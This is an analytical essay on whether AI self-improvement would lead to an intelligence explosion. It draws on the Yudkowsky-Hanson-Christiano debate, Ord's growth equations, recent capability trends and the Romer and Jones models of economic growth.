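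Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in a written exchange. Yudkowsky granted that a mediocre self-improver would come first, but he thought it might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolution. He also argued that similar designs can have very different effects. The first nuclear pile was already almost critical an hour before it went critical. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery, but they have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

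These examples show that a small change in design can have a large effect, but not that AI has reached, or will reach, a point where it does. Yudkowsky's other answer was the chain reaction again, now with multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. How soon anyone would notice the difference depends on how long a generation takes. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles after about 690 generations, which is less than 12 minutes if each generation lasts one second. If each lasts one month, a plausible time for training a new AI system, doubling would take 58 years.

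Alexander found the comparison confusing for a different reason. Neutrons disappear, but an AI can keep an improvement it has found, so any AI that can go on improving itself is past the threshold in some sense. He thought it more useful to ask whether the second breakthrough takes longer than the first, which is the comparison that r quantifies. The second might take longer because the easy discoveries have already been made, but the AI is now a little cleverer, which might make up for that.

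Alexander also doubted that AI would go straight from being little help to needing no help. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so he reasoned that there must be levels of ability sufficient for two thirds of AI research but not all of it. A sudden takeoff would require AI to skip those levels or pass through them in days, which he considered a specific prediction that needed specific evidence.

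Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed the moment when AI overtakes people as the main source of AI progress. Christiano claimed that AI would then be improving itself on the same timescale on which people had been improving it. This follows if total progress is the sum of the two contributions and AI's contribution rises without a jump. When the contributions are equal, total progress is only twice the human pace, and an AI that contributed much more than people did would have overtaken them earlier. But this doesn't limit how fast AI's contribution grows afterwards. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times the human contribution after a year.

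Events since then favour Christiano on the order and spacing of developments. Researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, two of Ord's examples of partly automated AI research. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still tentatively estimated that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. If the early systems count as mediocre self-improvers, they came years before any great one. Yudkowsky could answer that they were tools that humans used. In *Hard Takeoff* he had expected the real foom only once an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, and his month could start at that point.

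### Acceleration without a singularity

The growth equation makes the choice look starker than it is, because any value of r above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from writing the feedback as a power of A. He replaces kA^r with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

Suppose A increases at the rate f(A) = A log A, which for large A is greater than A but less than any power of A with an exponent above 1. The proportional growth rate is then log A, which rises with A, so A grows faster than any exponential. But log A grows exponentially, so A is the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date.

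A test based on an integral separates the two kinds of acceleration. At level A, climbing a small further distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the time the whole climb takes:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, there is a singularity at that time, provided that f(A) stays above zero, since otherwise A would stop growing. If the total is infinite, there is no singularity. The test is easier to follow in doublings of A. In the table below, A starts at 2, and the constants are chosen so that the first doubling takes a year.

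| Time taken, in months | f(A) = A | f(A) = A log A | f(A) = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Third doubling | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Tenth doubling | 12 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| First ten doublings | 120 | 41.5 | just under 24 |
| All doublings | no limit | no limit | 24 |

If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, each doubling is shorter than the last, but the doublings don't shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. A thousand doublings take about ten years and a million take about twenty. This growth is not a singularity, but it would still be alarming to live through.

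This result also limits what anyone can learn from measuring r, because whether there is a singularity depends on f over its whole range, and observers only ever see part of it. The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level and falls towards 1 as A grows. Researchers could therefore find an r above 1 in every year they checked, even though there would be no singularity. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite, though someone who had only the growth equation in mind would think it was approaching a singularity.

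Ord thinks A log A is plausible if the two factors have separate causes. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution could rise with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. He later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given the same justification in 2003. But the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push a process out of it. Ord says that if he had stopped here, the result would be little more than an interesting footnote.

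### When each turn takes time

The result becomes more important once the loop takes time. In a differential equation every gain feeds back immediately, but when each AI has to train a successor, ability rises in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here n counts the turns of the loop, and each turn adds f(A) to ability A. If f(A) = A² and ability starts at 1, it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. If each turn takes a year, ability reaches that last figure after five years, whereas the differential equation with the same f would have reached infinity after one. However steeply f rises, ability is still finite after a finite number of turns.

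A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns before some date, which is possible only if the turns get shorter. By Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times, meaning the lengths of the turns, have a finite sum and ability grows without limit. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many turns fit in before any date, so ability is still finite then. If ability never passes some level, even infinitely many turns do not produce a singularity. If both conditions hold, the turns take a finite total time, and ability passes every level before that total time has elapsed.

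Neither condition can make up for the other. Suppose that generation times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that each generation multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Ability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because the sum of the generation times has no limit. Now suppose that the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability. This process does have a singularity, because the times have a finite sum while the gains do not. However large the gains per generation, the growth curve can become vertical only if the generations get shorter.

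Yudkowsky's chip engineers, who run on the chips they design, meet both conditions. Their doublings take 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, which adds up to 36, so their speed would become infinite in month 36. But suppose the factories need at least a month to produce a new generation of chips, so the doubling time stops falling at one month. The first five doublings still take almost 35 months and leave the engineers 32 times as fast as they were at the start. By month 36 they are only 64 times as fast, and after that their speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth rather than an explosion.

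Monthly doublings multiply speed by 4,096 a year, and by the end of the fourth year the engineers are about 260,000 times as fast as when they began. With a floor of nine months, as in the earlier example with physical work, the doublings only become twice as frequent as they were at the start. The loop between engineers and chips is the same in both cases, so whether people could keep up depends on the minimum time each turn of the loop takes.

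Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some loops in AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Others take months, such as improving the main training run, and a few take seconds, such as rewriting the software through which a model uses tools. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research. An AI that kept redesigning the software around it without changing its weights would probably soon run out of useful improvements.

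When the floor keeps every turn at a month, growth is exponential only if each turn adds the same percentage. A fixed amount per turn makes growth linear, and a rising percentage makes it faster than exponential, though still finite at any given date. Yudkowsky could repeat his argument here and ask why the percentage should stay constant. Ord finds a constant percentage plausible but assumes it instead of deriving it. The floor removes the singularity, so a loop above the threshold is no longer guaranteed to outrun every human response by some fixed date.

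### Phases and ceilings

If generation time has a minimum and ability has a maximum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. It begins with the exponential progress that human researchers produce on their own. As AI does more of the research, generation times fall towards machine speeds and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Ability then levels off as it approaches its maximum. On this account, explosion and stall are stages of the same process.

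The ceiling could be at any of several levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Resources might run out well below that level, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Some skills might lack training data, especially those that people find hard to put into words. A limitation in the AI that began the process could also stop progress before it reached any of these ceilings.

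Where an intelligence explosion ends depends on which limit it reaches first. If it stopped at the limits of neural networks or of the available data, the result might be far beyond human ability in some fields and still make mistakes in others. Writers sometimes assume instead that it would be all-knowing and perfectly rational. Two explosions that started from different systems and stopped at such limits might also end at different levels.

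Ord partly supports Yudkowsky's doubts about predicting a takeoff from equations. Near the borderlines, tiny differences in returns or generation times lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

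### Growth spurts

The analysis so far has treated A as a single number that AI either can or cannot raise. But training and running a model involves many algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some than others. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop is strong enough to accelerate for a while and then weakens.

In the simplest example, an AI system needs two processes, and the total computation is the sum of what each uses. AI can reduce only the amount used by the second. Suppose that the second process uses 99 per cent of the total at the start, and the amount used by the first stays the same.

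| Efficiency of the second process | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 9.2 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0% |

The share in the last column is also the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second process. At first, almost all of each gain that AI makes in that process carries through to the whole system and feeds back into the loop. Once the second process is a thousand times as efficient, a further 1 per cent gain there adds only 0.09 per cent overall, so the feedback weakens even though AI is still as good at its part of the work.

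A spurt can also end because the algorithm has little room left to improve. If the programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip already use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, for example, their efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when someone wants a finished model to run faster. It will probably help less with the overall structure of a network, where testing an idea takes far more.

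In practice, human researchers can go on improving the first process. Once the second process needs almost no resources, overall efficiency grows exactly as fast as they improve the first. Progress then returns to a human pace. This requires only one necessary component that AI cannot improve, rather than a finely tuned law of diminishing returns, so the keyhole is wider than Yudkowsky thought for as long as AI can do only part of the work.

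His two-way choice holds up better for an AI that can improve every component, which is roughly what he meant by an AI that does AI theory as people do. Even then, because each turn takes time, growth can be steeply exponential rather than explosive, and a ceiling will end it. That leaves mainly his claim about speed, which never depended on a singularity. In the example above, the same chips end up supporting nearly a hundred times as much AI work. If that happened within a year, people would have very little time to react, even if progress then stalled.

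## Whether a mind's growth follows simple laws

Ord's equations describe how ability would rise if someone knew the returns to research and the generation times. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could forecast a takeoff from equations. He argued in *Hard Takeoff* that feedback would amplify the jumps, bottlenecks, windfalls and insights of real life, so he made only qualitative predictions.

His doubt could mean any of three things:

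- Nobody can predict the individual steps, such as which improvement an AI will find next.
- Nobody can find a regularity even in the total, so the AI's overall growth follows no usable law.
- The total follows a law for a while, but the law changes when the mind doing the research changes.

Economists do not predict individual inventions, so their growth models could still apply to a self-improving AI whose individual improvements were unpredictable. The models would be useless if the AI's total progress also followed no law. If the law changed as the AI's mind changed, economists could still use models, but the models would have to include the mind's effect on research.

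### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Yudkowsky himself explained why unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he considered a game between former world chess champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. He could not guess Kasparov's moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would win, because he knew Kasparov was trying to win and was very good at it. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns but can be confident of arriving. Programmers who write a chess program that plays better than they do are in the same position.

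One reader did not find this mysterious. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat turns the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature.

Predictions of this kind depend on knowing a goal, and they give little information about speed. A spectator who is sure that Kasparov will win may not know whether the game will take 25 moves or 60. Likewise, someone who knows that an AI is trying to improve itself, and is good at it, can predict that it will get better but not how fast.

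Events that are unpredictable individually can still have a predictable average rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates unpredictability with a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. The molecules of air in a tyre also collide unpredictably, and far more often, but there are so many of them that their separate pushes add up to a steady pressure. Pumping in twice as many molecules at the same temperature and volume doubles the pressure. This law holds because no single molecule matters much. Whether an AI's progress could follow a similar law depends partly on whether it comes from many small improvements or a few large ones.

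### Many growth curves, most of them regular

World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though economies consist of people whose individual choices are hard to predict. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) listed this among a dozen observations that might bear on self-improving AI. He wrote the report to turn the 2008 debate into a research problem about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or using intelligence to produce more intelligence. The trends he collected follow very different curves.

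| Process | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Exponentially more computing power | A roughly linear rise in chess rating |
| Chip making | Exponentially more money and research hours | Computing power that grew exponentially, and faster than the investment |
| Science | A number of papers that doubles about every 27 years | Roughly constant progress per year in many fields, on a cynical view that he shared |
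| Human evolution | No exponential increase in time between major changes | Large gains in mental ability |
| World economy | Exponentially growing investment | Exponentially growing output |

Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers the returns to thinking. He also warned against picking the curve that best suits one's view of AI, or treating the outcome as a random draw from the list. Most of the processes had behaved fairly regularly, which he took as a sign that each curve reflected the mechanism behind it. He wrote that anyone who calls the matter unknowable may be predicting less well than they could.

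By 2013, Yudkowsky accepted that growth driven by minds has regularities. His argument against simple laws was that these regularities might not hold if the minds changed, since the same kind of brain had produced all recorded technological progress.

### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky took this argument from economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a problem with the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data that showed lower unemployment when prices rose faster.

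Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2 per cent a year and agree their wages accordingly. Prices then rise by 5 per cent. Employers earn more from each sale while wages stay the same, so they hire more people, and unemployment falls from 6 per cent to 4. A government that saw this might decide to keep inflation at 5 per cent permanently. But workers would come to expect 5 per cent and ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to 6 per cent with inflation still at 5. The old curve relating inflation to unemployment was accurate only while the central bank tried to hold inflation down. The new policy changed people's expectations, which had helped produce the curve.

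The Lucas critique is the general point that a pattern observed under one policy may fail under another, because people adjust. It does not imply that unemployment follows no law. In this example a slightly longer equation works both before and after the change:

unemployment = 6 − ⅔ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The Phillips curve is the special case in which expected inflation stays at 2 per cent. Economists responded to Lucas by looking for *microfoundations*, models of the preferences, technology and limited resources that underlie such patterns and are less likely to change with policy.

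Yudkowsky made the same criticism of Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph of computing power followed the same line past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips would grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match.

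He illustrated the point with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thought it physically possible for a mind to think a million times faster than a person. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If a team of them designed the next generation of chips, the usual 18 months would give each of them 1.5 million years to think. The factories might still be slow, but it would be an odd coincidence if they kept the doubling time at exactly 18 months.

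This is a strong objection to extending old trends past the arrival of faster or better minds. The remedy is to add the missing variable, as economists already do when they include expectations in the equation for unemployment. In the earlier equation for chips, the missing variable is the engineers' speed. Yudkowsky asked for something similar in 2013 when he proposed microfoundations for the intelligence explosion. The Lucas critique, which came from within economics, gives economists a reason to build a deeper model.

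### The outside view

Hanson distrusted deeper models of things nobody has seen. He preferred what psychologists call the *outside view*, predicting how something will go from how similar things went before. For example, people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each trip to the shops. In experiments, people who pictured their plans in more detail became more optimistic and less accurate.

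In 2008 Hanson applied this to the next great change in the economy. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their spacing and size that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century. After that jump, the economy might double every week to every month. He expected people to object that the old rules would not apply to the next jump, as they had argued about internet companies.

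Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people choose different sets of similar cases, or reference classes. Hanson compared advanced AI with farming and industry, and Kurzweil with the past course of Moore's law. One participant in an online discussion compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0 per cent. Each could claim to be taking the outside view. Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis". He knew how to test rival causal explanations against the evidence, but not how to settle a disagreement between reference classes.

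In *The Weak Inside View*, from his collection with Hanson, Yudkowsky tried to say when each method of prediction works. Engineers can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they can predict every part of the problem precisely. For an ordinary project full of unforeseen delays, past projects are the best guide. For something new that has different causes, he thought people could only reason about those causes and draw loose conclusions. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up if engineers thought faster, but not that its doubling time would halve.

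Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer in their views than their methods suggest. Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if Hanson's series of growth jumps did not continue, and Hanson put the probability that it would not at between a quarter and a half. Those odds imply that he was using the past as a rough guide rather than a law.

### Tested abstractions

Hanson's main defence, in the December 2008 post *Test Near, Apply Far*, was that people should test their concepts on familiar matters, where they have plenty of evidence, before applying them to distant ones. He argued that it is far too easy to invent new theories. He returned to this in *Foom Debate, Again*, after Yudkowsky accused him of clinging to one true analogy. He claimed only that past jumps in growth provide a useful but weak starting estimate, and that growth economists have the best-tested concepts for refining it.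 He denied that a hidden law forces every jump to have the same causes or to arrive on schedule.

He granted that an AI able to redesign minds would be new and might make a difference. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and there had been only three lasting jumps in growth. He thought such an AI was therefore unlikely to cause a fourth, unless growth economists' categories gave some reason to think it was special.

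That is a fair starting point, but the estimate depends on the choice of reference class, and this objection applies to Hanson's choice as much as to anyone else's. If redesigning minds is counted as one new factor among dozens, its chance of causing a jump in growth is small. If the class is changes in the basic design of the inventing mind, there are hardly any cases, and one of them, the arrival of humans, sped up growth.

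Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson applied his standard evenly. Hanson had published a growth model in which computers do the work of people. Yudkowsky read it during the debate and complained that it included no minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions could be added to a standard model before it counted as untested. Hanson replied that the simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think into a single quantity of labour.

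This single quantity works well only when the things it combines are good substitutes for one another. Yudkowsky answered that having a hundred times as many people is not like working for a hundred times as many years, as software managers know. Later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he added that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. If AI raises the speed or quality of researchers instead of their number, a model that combines all three into one quantity could give the wrong answer, even though economists have tested it thoroughly on human workforces.

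Commenting on a draft of that report, Hanson pointed out that modelers can leave out a factor without believing it is negligible, since every model omits something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the omissions in this case all biased the forecast downwards. He ranked having more minds below having larger or faster ones, and both below having better-designed ones, but admitted that this ranking was informal. His criticism identifies variables that a model should separate but does not provide numbers for them.

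### Whether small insights average out

Hanson had another reason to expect smooth growth. He listed "lumpy design" among the things that make competitors' results differ, because results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. He thought that good tools require thousands of small insights. He did not spell out the statistics, but this implies that the luck in each insight should largely average out.

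Suppose a year's progress is the sum of independent improvements, each of which adds one unit on average but typically differs from that average by one unit. The year's total will typically differ from its expected value by about 1 per cent if there are 10,000 improvements, and by about 50 per cent if there are only four. An economy of millions of inventors is more like the first case, and so is an AI that improves by accumulating small fixes. An AI whose progress depends on a few great insights is more like the second, so its growth is harder to predict.

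Yudkowsky expected large insights and also thought feedback would undermine the averaging. A lucky discovery makes a self-improving AI better at finding the next one, so the luck can compound, whereas a fast molecule in a tyre does not make the other molecules faster.

The growth equation shows when that happens. The table compares two AIs that follow the same equation, after a lucky discovery has put one of them 1 per cent ahead. It shows how large that lead is once the other AI has become ten times as efficient as it was.

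| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Lead after tenfold growth | 0.3% | 1% | 11% |

Feedback shrinks a lead gained by luck if r is below 1, leaves it unchanged if r is exactly 1, and amplifies it only if r is above 1. Yudkowsky's point about averaging therefore depends on the loop being strong enough to accelerate, which is the matter in dispute.

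Even with r = 2, the equation is still useful for predicting dates. If the AI that starts behind reaches the singularity in ten years, the one that starts 1 per cent ahead reaches it about five weeks earlier. A forecaster who did not know about the discovery would predict the date of the explosion almost correctly, even though they would badly misjudge the AI's ability near the end.

A larger insight could change the equation itself. If r is above 1, an insight that permanently doubled k would halve the time left before the singularity, and averaging it with smaller improvements would not hide the effect. This is the best case for Yudkowsky's view, because the growth law would change with the mind.

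In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another post from 2008, he also wrote that progress might be close to exponential over short periods even inside a single mind. An AI would work on whatever improvement gave the highest return and switch to another as the easy gains ran out, which would even out the returns. Investors have a similar effect on an economy. Growth would then be smooth, but that would not guarantee that it continued at the same rate.

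### Trends in AI so far

AI progress has been more regular than one might expect from Yudkowsky's remarks in 2008. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power, more data or a larger network. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They found that ten times the computing power reduced the error by about 11 per cent, provided that developers used it well. The overall error follows a simple curve even though nobody can predict what a particular weight in the network will be after training.

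Scaling laws also relate a result to its inputs rather than to the date, so faster researchers alone would not invalidate them. But a better training method can shift the curve, and the laws do not predict when someone will find one.

Broader measures have followed regular trends, with one change of pace. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

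METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the most recent part of the trend is uncertain.

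Both measures count against the idea that AI progress follows no law. Both also changed pace, as one would expect if regularities last only as long as their causes. But the faster pace is not good evidence that AI has begun to improve itself, because it could have other causes. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on a training method that rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies were also spending far more on chips. The pace has been steady since then, but people still directed the research during that period, so the data don't show what would happen once AI did all of the work.

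### How the scale changes the curve

Epoch's index grows linearly, while METR's task length grows exponentially. The two trends do not contradict each other, because the shape of a growth curve depends partly on the scale used to measure progress.

Ord's clearest example is chess. Researchers usually measure chess programs with Elo ratings, on which progress has been roughly linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the standard scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore becomes ten times stronger each decade, which is exponential growth in strength even though its rating rises linearly.

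In 2013 Yudkowsky gave Elo ratings of about 2,700 for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and 3,202 for Deep Rybka 3, a later program that ran on about a fifth of the computing power. The later program's rating is 19 per cent higher, but it is about 18 times as strong.

The scale also affects whether returns seem to diminish. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 150 points to a chess program's Elo rating. Returns appear to diminish sharply on this scale, since each further 150 points takes twice as much additional computing power as the last. But 150 points multiply strength by about 2.4, so on the strength scale each doubling of computing power more than doubles the output. Yudkowsky had listed chess among possible reasons to expect an AI's self-improvement to fizzle out. Ratings alone do not settle whether it would, because self-improvement depends on how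 much better the program becomes at improving its successor, which neither scale measures.

Some scales can even produce a singularity out of slow, steady progress. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose an AI makes a mistake on 1 per cent of the steps in a task, and its developers reduce this by 0.2 percentage points every year. The average number of steps between mistakes would rise from 100 to 500 in four years, and become infinite by the end of the fifth.

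| Year | Steps that fail | Average steps per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 167 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 250 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 5 | 0% | infinite |

The last column follows the growth equation exactly with r = 2. Someone who saw only that column might suspect an intelligence explosion, although the AI has no part in improving itself and ends up merely reliable at one kind of task. Ord compares this with the early mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the hole's edge. Physicists showed that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre.

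Ord thinks METR's measure of task length behaves somewhat like the time between failures. If it went to infinity, AI could complete the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. That AI might still be worse than people at learning from few examples, learning on the job or being creative, and another AI might do the same tasks with much less computing power. Accelerating growth in this measure would be important, but it would not by itself show that intelligence was heading for a singularity.

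Some conclusions about growth don't depend on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures where each must grow without limit if the other does. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale. A quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm grows only exponentially, or even more slowly.

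Many growth models use algorithmic efficiency to avoid arguments over how to measure intelligence. Efficiency has a natural unit, since halving the computing power a task needs saves a definite amount of money. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or of AI labour. He regards them as giving something like a lower bound, because an AI could also do research that made it more intelligent.

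### What Fermi knew

Yudkowsky opened his 2013 report with a case in which someone predicted a runaway process. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor from layers of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. When his team pulled a control rod further out, he announced that the reaction would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later.

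At that point each neutron was producing 1.0006 others on average. The growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, each neutron would have produced 0.9946 others, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could not have foreseen that from a graph of the reaction's earlier behaviour, but he could from his understanding of how neutrons behaved, even though he could not predict what any single neutron would do.

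Nobody yet understands AI research as well as Fermi understood uranium. The argument from unpredictability is therefore a good reason to distrust a trend extended past a change in who does the research, and to give any forecast wide margins. But it does not show that a self-improving AI's growth would follow no law. Finding such a law would require knowing how much faster discoveries come when researchers become faster, more numerous or more capable, and how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder.

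## Improvements as goods: how growth theory models self-improvement

Economists model the pace of discovery with a standard equation that mostly dates from the 1990s. It treats a better method, such as a better algorithm, as a good that people produce by doing research. Unlike most goods, a method is not used up when people use it.

### A design and the ability to add

A lorry is a rival good, because only one firm can use it at a time. The design of a lorry is a *non-rival good*, since any number of factories can follow it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this difference. He assumed that firms produce many new designs deliberately, because they expect to profit from them.

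His example is a firm whose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. One factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 disks a year. A second factory with another 100 workers would double the amount of storage produced without a second design. In 20,000 hours, the engineers could have designed a 30-megabyte disk that the same factories could make. The firm would then have doubled all its inputs, including the design work, and tripled its output. In Solow's economy, doubling the machines alone raised output by only 26 per cent.

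Romer contrasted a design with a person's ability to add. That ability belongs to a body, which can be in only one place at a time. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when the person dies. His model therefore divides knowledge into skill, which is rival and limited by the length of a life, and designs, which can accumulate without limit. In this model, an engineer today has the same skill as one with equal schooling a century ago, and is more productive only because there are more designs to learn from. The standard model thus already included, as a simplification, Yudkowsky's premise that the human mind stayed constant while its inventions accumulated.

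AI makes skill much more like a design. A neural network's ability to add is stored in its weights, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with training the network. The chips each copy runs on are still rival. Economists can keep Romer's distinction between rival and nonrival goods, but they can no longer count a researcher's skill as rival when the researcher is an AI.

### The research equation

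Write A for the stock of designs and L for the skilled labour that goes into research. Romer's equation is then:

dA/dt = δLA

The constant δ is the productivity of research labour. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δL, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth for ever. Romer made discovery proportional to A partly for convenience, and he wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no evidence at the time that research opportunities were running out, but said that this kind of theory could not settle whether they would.

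Romer's equation also predicts that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that predictions of this kind did not fit the record of industrialised economies. Charles Jones proposed a modified model, which economists now usually write as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of technology, or algorithmic efficiency in models of AI |
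| dA/dt | How fast A is rising |
| L | The amount of research labour at work at that moment |
| δ | The productivity of research labour, which the equation treats as constant |
| λ | How much discovery gains from more simultaneous effort |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises |

Romer's equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery, because some of them duplicate one another's work or lose time coordinating it. With λ = 0.6, for example, the pace rises by 52 per cent.

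Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24 per cent when β = 0.4 and by 43 per cent when β = 0.8. Earlier discoveries can still help researchers when β is between 0 and 1. A team with twice the technology makes larger advances than before, but they are smaller as a percentage of what already exists.

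If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. If λ/β is 1.5 and the research workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, technology grows by 3 per cent a year. In Jones's model, long-run growth therefore depends on population growth, because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever.

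Non-rivalry makes a larger population an advantage in both models. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that in idea-based models it generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. Romer's equation gives the first result and Jones's gives the second.

If growth depends on how quickly the number of researchers can rise, as in Jones's equation, then AI researchers that people can copy could change growth a great deal. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, an annotated list of his work, describes the prospect of AI that assists or even replaces researchers as one of the forces that could offset a future slowdown in growth.

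### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They divided growth in various industries, products and firms into two factors, the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Everywhere they looked, the number of researchers was rising substantially and their productivity was falling sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the evidence from traditional industries, ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, implies that steady growth requires ever more research effort.

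This gives some support to Hanson's side of the debate, since later improvements in chips took more effort than earlier ones. But the same figures imply a large λ/β, nearly 5. If density doubled every two years for about forty years, it doubled 20 times, while an 18-fold rise in research effort is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density.

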